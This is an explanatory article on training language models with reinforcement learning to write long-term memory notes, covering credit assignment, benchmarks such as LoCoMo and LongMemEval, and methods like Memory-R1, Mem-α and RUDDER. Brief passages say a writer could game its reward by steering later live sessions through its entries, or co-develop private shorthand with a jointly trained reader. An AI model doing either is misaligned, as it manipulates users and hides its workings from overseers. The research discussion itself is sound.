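# Rewarding a language model's memory writes by their usefulness in later sessions

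## What a memory write is and why it is hard to reward

A large language model works from the text in its context window, the limited input it can process at once, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. To let an assistant use what a user told it last month, developers attach an external memory, a store of short notes that outlasts each conversation. In most such systems, a general-purpose model maintains the notes by following a prompt. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to do this. The model writes notes and earns a reward if they later lead to a correct answer to a question or success on a task.

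The delay between writing a note and using it makes memory writing hard to train. A note may go months before it is used, and many notes are never used at all. When a later answer is wrong, many earlier steps could have caused the error.

### The parts of a memory system

The memory bank is the store of notes, and each note is an entry. A session is one continuous conversation or piece of work, after which only the bank remains. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of updating and using the bank among three components. A writer turns what happened in a session into changes to the bank. When a question arrives, a retriever picks the entries that look relevant, often by how similar they are to the question. A reader, usually another language model, then answers from those entries. The reader never sees the old conversation, so any fact the writer left out is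 permanently lost.

Some memory banks are a flat list, while others are divided into parts. The bank in *Mem-α* (2025) has a core memory for basic facts about the user, a semantic memory for general knowledge and an episodic memory for particular experiences.

A memory write is one operation on the bank. The writer receives new dialogue, or facts drawn from it, along with similar existing entries. It can add an entry, update one (same identifier, new text), delete one, or leave the bank unchanged. Leaving it unchanged is often right, since much of what people type to an assistant is greetings, thanks and temporary matters that won't be useful in later sessions.

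### Buddy and Scout

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to show how a memory writer goes wrong. A user mentions in session 1 that they have adopted a dog, Buddy, and in session 5 mentions a second dog, Scout. In session 20 they ask how many dogs they have.

| | Good update | Mistaken delete-and-add |
|---|---|---|
| Bank after session 1 | The user adopted a dog named Buddy. | The user adopted a dog named Buddy. |
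| Write in session 5 | Update the Buddy entry | Delete the Buddy entry, add a new one |
| Bank after session 5 | The user adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout. | The user adopted a dog named Scout. |
| Answer in session 20 | Two | One |

In the transcript behind the example, a man named Andrew tells a friend that the family has named their pup Scout. The untrained writer treated this as a replacement for the memory bank's entries about Buddy. It deleted two of them, one on the adoption and one on how Andrew enjoys walking Buddy, and added one about Scout. The new entry is true, short and in the right format, so it looks fine on the day it is written. The harm comes from the deletions, which nobody notices until someone asks about the missing information.

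Instead of updating Buddy's entry, the writer could add a second one for Scout. That would also be a good write, because the reader would still answer "two" as long as the retriever returned both entries.

### Why prompts and labelled examples fall short

The obvious way to get a memory writer is to give a capable model good instructions. Fei and colleagues say the writer must separate lasting facts from greetings and from the assistant's own suggestions, keep exact names and numbers, and record both the old and new states when something changes. It must also reconcile new evidence with existing entries and produce output that the surrounding software accepts. Even with instructions covering all this, the model must make the hard judgements itself. The prompt in *Memory-R1* instructs the writer to delete an entry that a new fact contradicts, such as when a user who loved cheese pizza now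 dislikes it. That rule is sensible, but the untrained writer wrongly treated a second dog as contradicting the first.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024 on 97 questions about short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT, running the same model but relying on its stored notes, answered 58% correctly, and Coze answered 33%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, the same mistake as in the Buddy example. Coze often failed to record facts the user revealed only indirectly.

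Those systems are now old, and prompted writers have improved. Fei and colleagues changed only the writer and averaged scores over four memory frameworks and six measures. Prompted models scored from 44.4, for a small open model, to 54.6, for Claude Opus 5. A small model they trained to write memories scored 55.5, up from 47.7 before training. Changing the writer alone therefore moved the score by about ten points. The best prompted model came within a point of the trained one, on a 20% sample of the test questions, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is hopeless. But it does suggest that training can bring a cheap model up to the level of an expensive one.

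The errors are often mundane. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a user who became fascinated with parrots and reconsidered an old dislike, but the memory system stored "Dislikes parrots". Another user corrected the assistant and reported that their health had worsened to "Poor", but the memory bank still listed it as "Good". Across the systems they tested, such errors arose and accumulated as the writer extracted and updated facts, and then spread to the answers.

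It is hard to train a model on labelled examples of correct writes. Yan and colleagues, in *Memory-R1*, call it impractical to label every operation. HaluMem's two datasets, built to test systems, contain about 15,000 annotated memory points, which gives some idea of the labour. It is also often unclear what the label should be. With Buddy and Scout, a merged entry and a pair of entries are both acceptable, and which works better depends on the retriever, the reader and the later questions. A stronger model can supply the examples instead, and the Memory-R1 team built a comparison model by imitating GPT-5. But as Fei and colleagues point out, copying a teacher can't rank the many valid ways of recording a fact by how useful they turn out to be. Reward from later use can provide that ranking, at least in principle.

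### The reinforcement learning involved

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Training adjusts a policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $a$ in situation $s$. For a writer, $s$ is the new dialogue plus the bank (or the part the writer sees), and $a$ is the operation with its text.

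Each write changes the bank, $M_{t+1} = T(M_t, a_t)$, where $M_t$ is the bank before write $a_t$ and $T$ is the software that carries the write out. The next write starts from $M_{t+1}$. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) stress in *Memory-R2* that memory therefore turns a model's past actions into part of its future environment. A writer that deleted Buddy in session 5 has a different bank in session 6 from one that didn't.

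A reward is a number attached to an event, for instance $r = 1$ if the answer in session 20 is "two" and $r = 0$ otherwise. An episode is everything that training treats as one unit, here the twenty sessions with the question at the end. A rollout is one sampled run through the episode. Models generate words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same episode will usually produce different memory banks.

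The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The reward for "two" comes 15 sessions after the Scout write. If we discount once per session, that reward counts for 0.86 toward the write with $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.21 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and nothing with $\gamma = 0$. The discount factor thus helps set the writer's planning horizon, which is how long after a write a consequence can come and still be rewarded in training.

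A raw score is hard to learn from, because a reward of 1 may mean a good writer or an easy question. Several of the memory-writing projects use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts with one another. It samples a group of them and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the outputs in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four rollouts of the dog example, with a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43:

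| Rollout | What the writer did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updated the entry to two dogs | Two | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Deleted Buddy, added Scout | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Wrote nothing about Scout | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Updated the entry to two dogs, then deleted it in session 12 | Unknown | 0 | −0.58 |

Rollouts 1 and 4 contain the same good write in session 5. Training reinforces it in one and discourages it in the other, because the simplest version of the method gives every write in a rollout the same advantage. An unrelated note about the user's job, written in session 9 of rollout 2, is also penalized for the missing dog. Averaged over enough groups, the good update should still be reinforced overall, since it leads to the right answer more often than the alternatives do. But that may take a great many rollouts, each twenty sessions long. And if all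 four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Fei and colleagues note that this happens often when groups are small and answers are scored only as right or wrong.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the memory writer was at fault. Chen and colleagues describe a process in which the system extracts facts, updates the bank, retrieves entries and composes a reply, and the final score is the same whichever step failed. For example, the bank may hold entries for both dogs, but the retriever may return only one.

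### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most of the evidence on trained writers comes from two collections of dialogues with questions attached. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, LoCoMo. In each conversation, two invented people chat over several months about their lives and sometimes share pictures. Language models wrote the conversations from assigned personas and timelines of events, and human annotators checked and edited them. Reported sizes differ because the benchmark has more than one version. The conversations in the 2024 paper averaged 300 turns and 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), over up to 35 sessions. Recent work mostly uses ten longer conversations, of about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens each.

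Some LoCoMo questions need a single fact, others combine several, some depend on dates, and some also need general knowledge. Most memory papers leave out a further set of adversarial questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains that this reduces the total from 1,986 to 1,540, or roughly 150 per conversation.

LongMemEval, from Wu and colleagues, is closer to how people use an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an AI. The history for each question is about 115,000 tokens in the standard setting, and 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens in the longer one. The relevant facts appear in up to six sessions among many unrelated ones, and the user usually mentions them while asking about something else. The questions test whether a system can recall a detail, combine sessions, reason about dates, keep up with changes, and decline to answer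 when the user never mentioned the relevant fact. In one question, which closely resembles the dog question, a user refers in separate chats to a piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set they are thinking of selling, and then asks how many musical instruments they own. The answer is four, but a system would get it wrong if its memory recorded the drum set as sold.

When used for training, LoCoMo tests more of the writer's work than LongMemEval does. Each LoCoMo conversation has many questions, all answered from the same memory bank, while each LongMemEval history has only one, which leaves nearly all of the writer's work untested.

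The best systems already score highly on both benchmarks. *EnSIMem* (2026) reports about 90% on LoCoMo and 92.8% on LongMemEval. LoCoMo may leave little room for improvement, because an audit, Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers. A faultless system would score about 94% under strict marking. In practice the marking is lenient, and the language model that usually acts as judge accepted up to 63% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. Penfield Labs also objects that a history in LongMemEval's shorter setting now fits inside a modern context window, so a model can pass by reading everything and keeping no notes. A successor, LongMemEval-V2, covers work instead of chat. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), its questions cover the workflows and recurring failures that an agent encountered while operating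 websites.

LoCoMo and LongMemEval both use recorded sessions, so Scout arrives in session 5 and the question in session 20 stays the same whatever the writer did in session 1. The practical problem with such material is how to reward a write that is used fifteen sessions later, when dozens of other writes, a retriever and a reader also affect the score. The other problem is what kind of planning this reward trains. A writer rewarded for results in session 20 has a reason to prepare for session 20, which is the purpose of a memory. With recorded sessions, it can only prepare. In live sessions, where what the user or the agent does next depends on what the memory bank contains, it could also increase its reward by writing entries that push those sessions toward whatever scores well.

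## Scoring a memory bank by the answers it later supports

The most direct way to train a memory writer is to let it finish a bank, have a reader model use the bank to answer questions about the original conversations, and reward the writer for correct answers. Most published systems do some version of this. They differ in how many writes share one reward and in whether they also train the reader, and both choices affect what the writer learns.

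### The basic procedure

Training starts from a recorded conversation with questions and reference answers attached, such as one from LoCoMo. One round goes like this:

1. The writer receives the conversation piece by piece, in order, and issues its memory writes. The software carries out each one, so later writes start from the changed bank.
2. After the last piece, writing stops and the bank stays fixed.
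3. For each question, the retriever selects some entries.
4. The reader answers from the question and those entries, without access to the conversation.
5. A scoring rule compares the answer with the reference and returns a number.
6. The trainer repeats steps 1 to 5 to get several rollouts of the same conversation, computes their advantages, and adjusts the writer's parameters.

Written out, training maximizes

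$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S\big(g(q_j,\phi(M,q_j)),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

where $M$ is the finished bank, $\phi$ the retriever, $g$ the reader, $S$ the scoring rule, and $q_j$ and $y_j$ the $m$ questions and their reference answers. In its simplest form, the update for rollout $i$ is $A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the advantage times the direction that makes the rollout's writes more likely. Only the writer's own probabilities appear in it. The retriever can therefore be an ordinary keyword search, and the reader can be a model that the trainer has no way of modifying.

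The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to label individual writes. But an entry receives reward only if a later question is about it, the retriever returns it and the reader uses it, so a true and important note receives none if its wording makes the retriever miss it.

In most of these systems, the writer doesn't see the questions while it writes. If it did, it could store only the answers.

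### Rewarding a single write

*Memory-R1*, which Yan and colleagues released in August 2025, was one of the first systems of this kind. It makes the problem of delay much smaller than it is in real use. For each fact drawn from a turn of dialogue, the writer picks one of the four operations. The reader then answers from the resulting bank, and the reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

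Each of the writer's training items consists of a partial bank, one dialogue turn and the questions linked to that turn, rather than a whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini builds the partial bank from the turns just before that one. The paper's appendix gives the number of preceding turns as 24 in its text and 50 in its pseudocode, so anyone reproducing the work would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

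For the turn in which Andrew names the new dog Scout, the item would pair a bank of recent facts with a question such as "How many dogs does Andrew have?" GRPO samples several candidate operations for this item and compares how well the reader answers after each. Little credit assignment remains, because the candidates start from the same bank and differ only in the write.

This convenience has drawbacks. A LoCoMo session has about twenty turns, so the partial bank covers one to three sessions. If Buddy came up four sessions before Scout, the Buddy entry would probably be missing from the item, and the writer would have no chance to delete it by mistake. It has to learn to avoid that mistake from facts that are closer together. It apparently does, since the trained writer handled the real Scout passage with a single update. But these items don't reward the writer for leaving the bank in good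 order for its own later writes. And since the items come from turns that matter to some question, the writer gets little practice at ignoring small talk.

The pseudocode for the training loop differs slightly. In it, the writer starts from an empty bank and works through several turns before the question arrives. If the team trained it that way, several writes would share each reward.

Yan and colleagues split LoCoMo's 1,540 questions into 152 for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing, so the training set is about as large as one conversation's question set. They compared seven systems, each on two small open models, and the table below shows four. Mem0, the strongest system that involved no training, is a prompted memory system with the same four operations. A supervised variant imitates GPT-5. The other two use reinforcement learning, one with GRPO and one with Proximal Policy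 Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing rollouts in a group. F1 and BLEU-1 measure word overlap between an answer and the reference, and "Judge" is the percentage of answers that a language model marked correct.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge | Qwen-2.5-7B: F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 22.2 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 53.3 |
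| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.8 | 33.0 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 30.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1, PPO | 41.1 | 32.9 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1, GRPO | 45.0 | 37.5 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 61.5 |

With Llama, the GRPO version beats Mem0 by 48% in F1 and 69% in BLEU-1 (the paper's discussion of its results swaps these two figures). That is a large gain from training on 152 questions. GRPO's lead over imitation is smaller, at 4 points on the judge's measure with Llama and 0.4 with Qwen, and PPO does worse than imitation with both models. So most of the improvement over Mem0 comes from training the system at all, and a smaller part comes from rewarding outcomes.

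The team also trained the reader, in a separate stage, so it is hard to tell how much the writer contributed to these figures. On Llama, the paper's ablations give judge scores of 47.8 for a baseline without reinforcement learning, 59.9 with the writer trained, and 62.7 for the full system. This suggests that training the writer produced much of the gain, though the paper leaves some doubt about which components were used for each score.

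The team then ran the LoCoMo-trained systems on LongMemEval without further training. With Llama, the judge's score rose from 44.2 to 55.4 under GRPO. With Qwen, it rose from 53.2 to 57.8 under GRPO but fell to 47.4 under PPO, so the skill did not carry over under every training method.

### Rewarding a whole history of writes

*Mem-α*, from September 2025, drops the ready-made partial bank. The writer starts with an empty one, works through every chunk of a long input, and faces the questions only at the end. For each question, a fixed keyword search picks entries and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model answers. The writer itself is a 4-billion-parameter model. Its reward for the writes it makes on chunk $t$ has four parts:

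$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

- $r_1$ is answer correctness, for instance the fraction of questions answered correctly from the final bank.
- $r_{2,t}$ is the fraction of the chunk's memory operations that had the right format and ran without error.
- $r_3$ is compression, or one minus the length of the bank divided by the length of the input.
- $r_{4,t}$ is the fraction of the chunk's operations that a language model judged to be valid in content.

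The correctness and compression terms have no $t$ because they depend on the final bank, so every write in the rollout shares them. Format and content validity are scored separately for the writes on each chunk. The default weights are $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, although $\gamma$ is 1 in the paper's implementation notes.

Suppose a rollout answers 7 of 10 questions correctly with a bank half as long as the input. On chunk 3, all the operations run and three of four are valid in content, so its reward is $0.7 + 1 + 0.025 + 0.075 = 1.8$. On chunk 4, half the operations fail on both counts, so its reward is $0.7 + 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 1.275$. The two rewards differ only in their local terms. Both would be unchanged even if chunk 3 had supplied all seven correct answers and chunk 4 none.

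When every rollout in a group gets the same score, the writer has nothing to learn from. Asking many questions of each bank makes such ties rarer. Suppose the system answers a question correctly one time in ten. With one such question per bank, all four rollouts in a group of four tie about 66% of the time. With ten such questions, all four totals tie only about 4% of the time, assuming the answers are independent.

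Training raised the small writer's average score on the validation tasks from 0.389 to 0.642. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to write to the same kind of bank, scored 0.517. The trained writer also kept about twice as much text (7,900 tokens, up from 3,900), so part of what it learned was to write more down.

*Mem-α* is best known for its transfer to longer inputs. The team trained the memory writer on inputs of at most 30,000 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 474,000. On the longer benchmark, the writer averaged 0.592, against 0.502 for a system that stored the raw text and retrieved two chunks per question. The result is real, but the writer's task on each chunk stays much the same as the input grows, and the parts of the bank that hold facts and events have no size limit. For the 474,000-token input, the bank reached 323,000 tokens, about two thirds of the original. The raw-text system did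 better on LongMemEval (0.581 against 0.520), the part of the benchmark closest to an assistant's memory.

The reward weights strongly affect the results. Removing the content term lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.543, which the paper calls catastrophic, though this is still well above the untrained model. Raising the compression weight from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered scores more on some tasks. On one that requires storing labelled examples for later classification, the bank shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800 and the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176. The team also left out tasks in which new information contradicts old, because it found the existing datasets unrealistic, so no training task targeted the judgement needed in the Buddy and Scout case.

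*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no local reward terms. Its model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and, after each one, overwrites a single memory of 1,024 tokens. At the end it answers a question from that memory, and a rule-based checker scores the answer 1 or 0. Training gives every memory update in the rollout the same advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean reward. After training on documents of about 60,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter version, with a context window of 8,000 tokens, answered 80% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71% at 3.5 million. A model of the same size built for million-token windows fell from 60% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000.

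So a single reward, spread evenly over the dozen or so memory updates that a training document needs, can teach a model to take good notes. But MemAgent sees the question before it starts reading, whereas an assistant has to decide what to save before it knows what it will be asked. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that MemAgent averaged 48.3 over thirteen benchmarks when it could see the question and 29.6 when it couldn't. On LongMemEval, its score fell from 55.4 to 7.6. A model that has learned to take notes for a known question is poor at judging what might be useful later.

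Zhang and colleagues designed their own training for questions that the writer hasn't seen. For each input they sample 16 rollouts of the writer, each of which produces a finished bank, and put the same set of questions to all 16. They use "memory session" for the writer's work on one chunk, and each answer comes from a separate question session. The reward for memory session $k$ in rollout $i$ is

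$$R_{\text{mem}}^{i,k} = \lambda\, r_{\text{tool}}^{i,k} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{\text{outcome}}^{i,j}$$

The sum is the average score of the $M$ question sessions that used that rollout's bank. The other term is the fraction of valid operations in the memory session, weighted by $\lambda = 0.5$. If a bank supports six correct answers out of ten, every memory session that helped build it receives 0.6 plus half its own fraction of valid operations.

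The method compares memory sessions only with other memory sessions, and question sessions only with other attempts at the same question. Otherwise, every attempt at an easy question would look skilful. When Zhang and colleagues compared all the sessions in one group instead, the average over the thirteen benchmarks fell from 75.9 to 70.0.

Giving every write an equal share of the reward suits some material better than others. The same paper introduces Ledger-QA, in which a user mentions purchases over as many as 500 sessions and the questions are about totals. Nearly every write there affects the answer, and one lost purchase can make it wrong. The general system scored 38.2 on the judge's measure before any training on such ledgers, and a version trained on them scored 53.0. In most conversations, though, a question depends on a handful of writes, and the rest receive credit or blame for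 an answer they didn't affect. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation even within one memory session, since all its operations share the same advantage.

### Freezing or training the reader

Memory-R1 and Mem-α freeze the reader while the writer learns. Fei and colleagues do the same and give the clearest reason for it. If both models learn together, answers can improve because the reader got better, even though the bank is still incomplete. They also freeze the judge and do not show it the retrieved entries, so only the bank changes between the writer and the reward.

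This effect can be large. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on AI memory, held a set of good notes fixed and trained only the model that used them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 points across its benchmarks. Someone who trained both models and looked only at the final score could credit the note-writing model with a gain of that size even if the notes hadn't improved.

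The case for training the reader is that the whole system works better. Zhang and colleagues use one model as both writer and reader, and train it on both roles at once. When they trained the roles in separate stages, the average over the thirteen benchmarks was 11.2 points lower. That is a strong argument if the aim is to ship a system, but it is weaker evidence about the notes, because the comparison is based on answer scores and the reader can also search the original text. With that search switched off, the average dropped from 75.9 to 57.7. A writer in this setup can leave out a fact and still be rewarded, as long as the reader finds the fact in the source.

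In *Memory-R1*, Yan and colleagues train the writer against a frozen reader, then train the reader with the writer fixed. Training the reader helped more when the memory bank was better. It raised the judge's score by 5 points when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model managed the bank, and by almost 16 when GPT-4o-mini did.

A writer trained with a frozen reader learns to produce notes that work with that reader and its retriever, and these may suit another reader less well. In *Memory-R2*, the follow-up to Memory-R1, Yan and colleagues report that their gains carry over to other readers, so the problem may be mild. The risk is greater when the writer and reader are trained together, since they could develop shorthand that works only between them. A practical test of a trained writer is to give its finished banks to a reader that took no part in training, and compare that reader's answers with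 those it gives using the untrained writer's banks.

### Choosing what to score

Exact match takes little compute and uses no judge model that the system could learn to exploit. It works in Memory-R1 partly because the reader is prompted to answer in fewer than five or six words. But it doesn't account for meaning. If the reference is "two dogs" and the reader answers "two", a strict match gives 0, and the writer gets no reward for a good memory bank. A nearly right answer also scores the same 0 as a hopeless one.

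A graded score can separate those cases. In Hy-Memory's training, for example, a judge gives partial credit against a written rubric. However, the judge is a second model whose preferences become part of the reward, and in Memory-R1 a judge-based reward made the reader's answers longer. Averaging exact-match scores over many questions answered from one bank, as in the tie calculation above, provides some of the benefit of grading without a judge. That is probably the better place to start for short factual answers.

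The designer must also decide whether to use questions to score the bank. Questions are easy to run in large numbers against one bank, and each has a known answer. But the choice of questions determines what the model is rewarded for storing. A model trained on LoCoMo learns to keep facts about people's lives, and isn't rewarded for recording that a certain website rejects dates in the European format.

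Rewarding the success of a whole task avoids that problem, because anything that helps the agent finish can earn reward. Lu, Sun and colleagues do this in *Beyond the Context Window* for agents that use tools over many steps. Their agent periodically replaces its history with its own summary, and training optimizes the summaries together with the rest of the agent's behaviour. The summaries are used within a single task, but the same reward could apply to a memory bank kept after the task ends.

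Agents fail at tasks for many more reasons than readers fail at questions. An agent may record a supplier's price correctly, then fail because a tool call returns an error, and the reward then penalizes the note. *HiMPO* (2026) calls this "causally entangled" credit, because memory updates, tool calls, observations and reasoning all contribute to the outcome and the final reward doesn't separate their effects. Most of these other causes are absent with a frozen reader and a fixed question. This is a good reason for a first attempt at training a writer to begin with questions, and to move to tasks once there is a way to divide the credit.

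### Released models

Several models trained this way to write memories are open to inspection. Fei and colleagues released the weights of Hy-Memory-30B-A3B in October 2026, and the model works inside several existing memory systems. The *Mem-α* paper links to its models, data and code. The first version of *MemAgent* (2025) promised to release the weights and training code. Zhang and colleagues have published their code.

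Less is public about commercial products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, includes the model's own summaries in the reinforcement learning that trains its Composer model. When Composer's context reaches a set length, the model pauses, summarizes it and continues from the summary. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes an OpenAI coding model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compacting its history. In both cases, the model writes notes to itself within a single task. The makers of the large assistants have published little about how they train models to write the notes that carry over from one conversation to the next.

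## Carrying reward back to a distant memory write: methods from deep reinforcement learning

The problem of crediting an early memory for a late reward is much older than language models that keep notes. In the classic version, an agent in a small simulated world sees or stores something early, then spends a long time on unrelated activity. It earns a reward at the end only if it still has what it stored. Between about 1999 and 2021, several groups found ways to carry that reward back to the early step. They tested their methods in grids, mazes and video games, so the scores don't show how well the methods would work for a model that writes text. But language-model researchers have adopted some of the ideas, and the methods show that an agent with a small discount factor can sometimes still plan far ahead.

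### How distance and noise hide a useful write

With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps later counts for $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of its value. With 0.99, it counts for 0.61. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor $\gamma$ reaches about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, where a reward counts for roughly 37% of its value. This reach is 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 removes the shrinkage but lets in noise, because the return for an early step then includes every unrelated reward along the way. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, worked out the damage for a task with three phases. The agent does something useful, collects unrelated rewards for a while, and finally earns a reward that depends on the first phase. Without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update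 to the early behaviour is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\text{Var}\big[\sum_{t \in \text{middle}} r_t\big]\, C(\theta) + \text{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no middle phase}]}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the parameter change computed from one episode and $C(\theta)$ doesn't depend on the rewards. Once the middle rewards vary a lot, the ratio falls in inverse proportion to their variance.

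In the team's standard set-up, the middle phase has 120 spots, each with a 30% chance of holding an apple worth 5 points. An agent that eats every apple earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The final reward is 10 points for a right choice and 1 for a wrong one. Detecting that 9-point gap at twice its standard error would take about sixty episodes with each early behaviour. An untrained agent may only rarely produce the useful behaviour by chance.

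A memory writer has the same trouble if its reward is the sum of all later results. Suppose each of sessions 6 to 19 in the dog example ends in an unrelated task that succeeds half the time. Those fourteen tasks give the total a standard deviation of 1.9, while a correct answer about the dogs adds only 1. MemAgent shares one advantage among all writes, which amounts to no discounting. Distance alone therefore doesn't weaken the signal, but noise from the rest of the rollout still does.

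### Writing to memory as an action

Around 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, gave an agent a few bits of external memory and added actions that set or clear them. At each step the agent sees the bits along with its current observation. It learns to use the memory actions by trial and error, just as it learns its other actions. A language model that chooses among adding, updating and deleting memory entries uses the same approach, with text instead of bits.

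In the main task, a cart must drive to a loading point and back to an unloading point, but it can't see whether it is carrying a load. The agent can solve this with one bit of memory, which it sets at the unloading end and clears on reaching the load. It drives right while the bit is set and left once the bit is cleared. Two learning algorithms did about equally well, and most runs settled on the optimal nine steps.

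The team then added a second loading point where picking up the load ruins the trial. One of the algorithms, SARSA(1), punishes every choice in a ruined trial equally, and it never settled on a good policy. The other, VAPS(1), scales the update for each action by

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(N_{x,u} - \mathbb{E}[N_{x,u}]\right)$$

where $N_{x,u}$ is how often the agent took action $u$ on seeing $x$, the expectation is how often its policy would normally do so, and $c$ is a constant. An unusual action therefore gets most of the credit or blame, and VAPS(1) consistently came close to the optimum. The $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ term in the update for today's memory writers has a similar effect. If a writer nearly always keeps the Buddy entry and deletes it once, training adjusts the deletion more strongly than the routine writes around it. That helps only when the decisive write is unusual, and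 these trials lasted at most a few dozen steps.

*The act of remembering* (2020) defines an external memory as a set of memory states together with the ways an agent can change them. If the memory is expressive enough, an agent that looks only at the memory and its current observation can do as well as the best agent that uses its whole history. So a good policy for writing to such a memory exists, but the agent still has to learn it from delayed rewards.

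### RUDDER: paying when the outcome becomes predictable

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed moving the reward to the steps that decide the outcome. The method works like this:

1. Train a network on finished episodes to predict the total return from the steps so far. RUDDER uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time.
2. Pay each step the change in the prediction, $\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$.
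3. At the end, pay whatever difference remains between the last prediction and the true return.
4. Train the agent on these new rewards.

Take the dog rollout in which the writer made the right update in session 5 and deleted it in session 12. With invented predictions, the rewards might be:

| Moment | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Update to two dogs, session 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
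| Deletion, session 12 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Wrong answer, session 20 | 0 | −0.1 |

The rewards still add up to 0, the score for a wrong answer. But the good write now gets a positive reward and the deletion a negative one, whereas basic GRPO would discourage both. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this doesn't change which policy is best, because each episode's total reward stays the same. If the predictor is perfect, expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

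The gain grows with the delay. In one of the team's artificial tasks, only the first action affects the expected reward at the end, and random events add noise in between. This is the average number of episodes each method needed, over 100 trials:

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Averaging whole returns | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
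| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Q-learning, which passes value estimates back through the steps, suffers most from the distance. RUDDER's figure hardly moves.

RUDDER's advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games. Its final score was higher than its PPO baseline's in 29 games and lower in 23, though it did better on games chosen for their delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM takes extra time to train, struggles with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. All three problems could arise with a history of hundreds of chat sessions.

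### Temporal Value Transport: following a read back to its source

RUDDER needs an extra network to work out which steps mattered. Hung and colleagues, at DeepMind, used the agent's own memory reads instead. Their agent stores a summary of every moment and retrieves summaries by similarity. If it strongly retrieves a memory from moment $i$ at a later moment $j$, the algorithm takes this as a sign that moment $i$ mattered, and adds a third term to the return that the agent learns from there:

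$$G_i = (r_i + \alpha \hat V_j) + \gamma \hat V_{i+1}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the agent's prediction of the reward still to come. The added term, $\alpha \hat V_j$, is the value sent back from the read, with $\alpha$ set to 0.9. In practice, the algorithm spreads this term over past moments in proportion to the attention each receives. It does so only when a read is strong enough, and it skips very recent moments, which ordinary discounting already covers.

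In the main test, the agent spends five seconds in a two-room maze with a coloured square on one wall, then 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally chooses the matching square from four. The three baselines were an agent with no external memory, one with external memory, and one whose memory also had to let it reconstruct what it had seen. None of them learned to look for the square. The third scored about 4.5, slightly above the 3.25 expected from guessing. With value transport added, the agent reliably sought out the square. It even learned faster than the same agent without transport did when apples were worth nothing, and it still learned with a 60-second delay.

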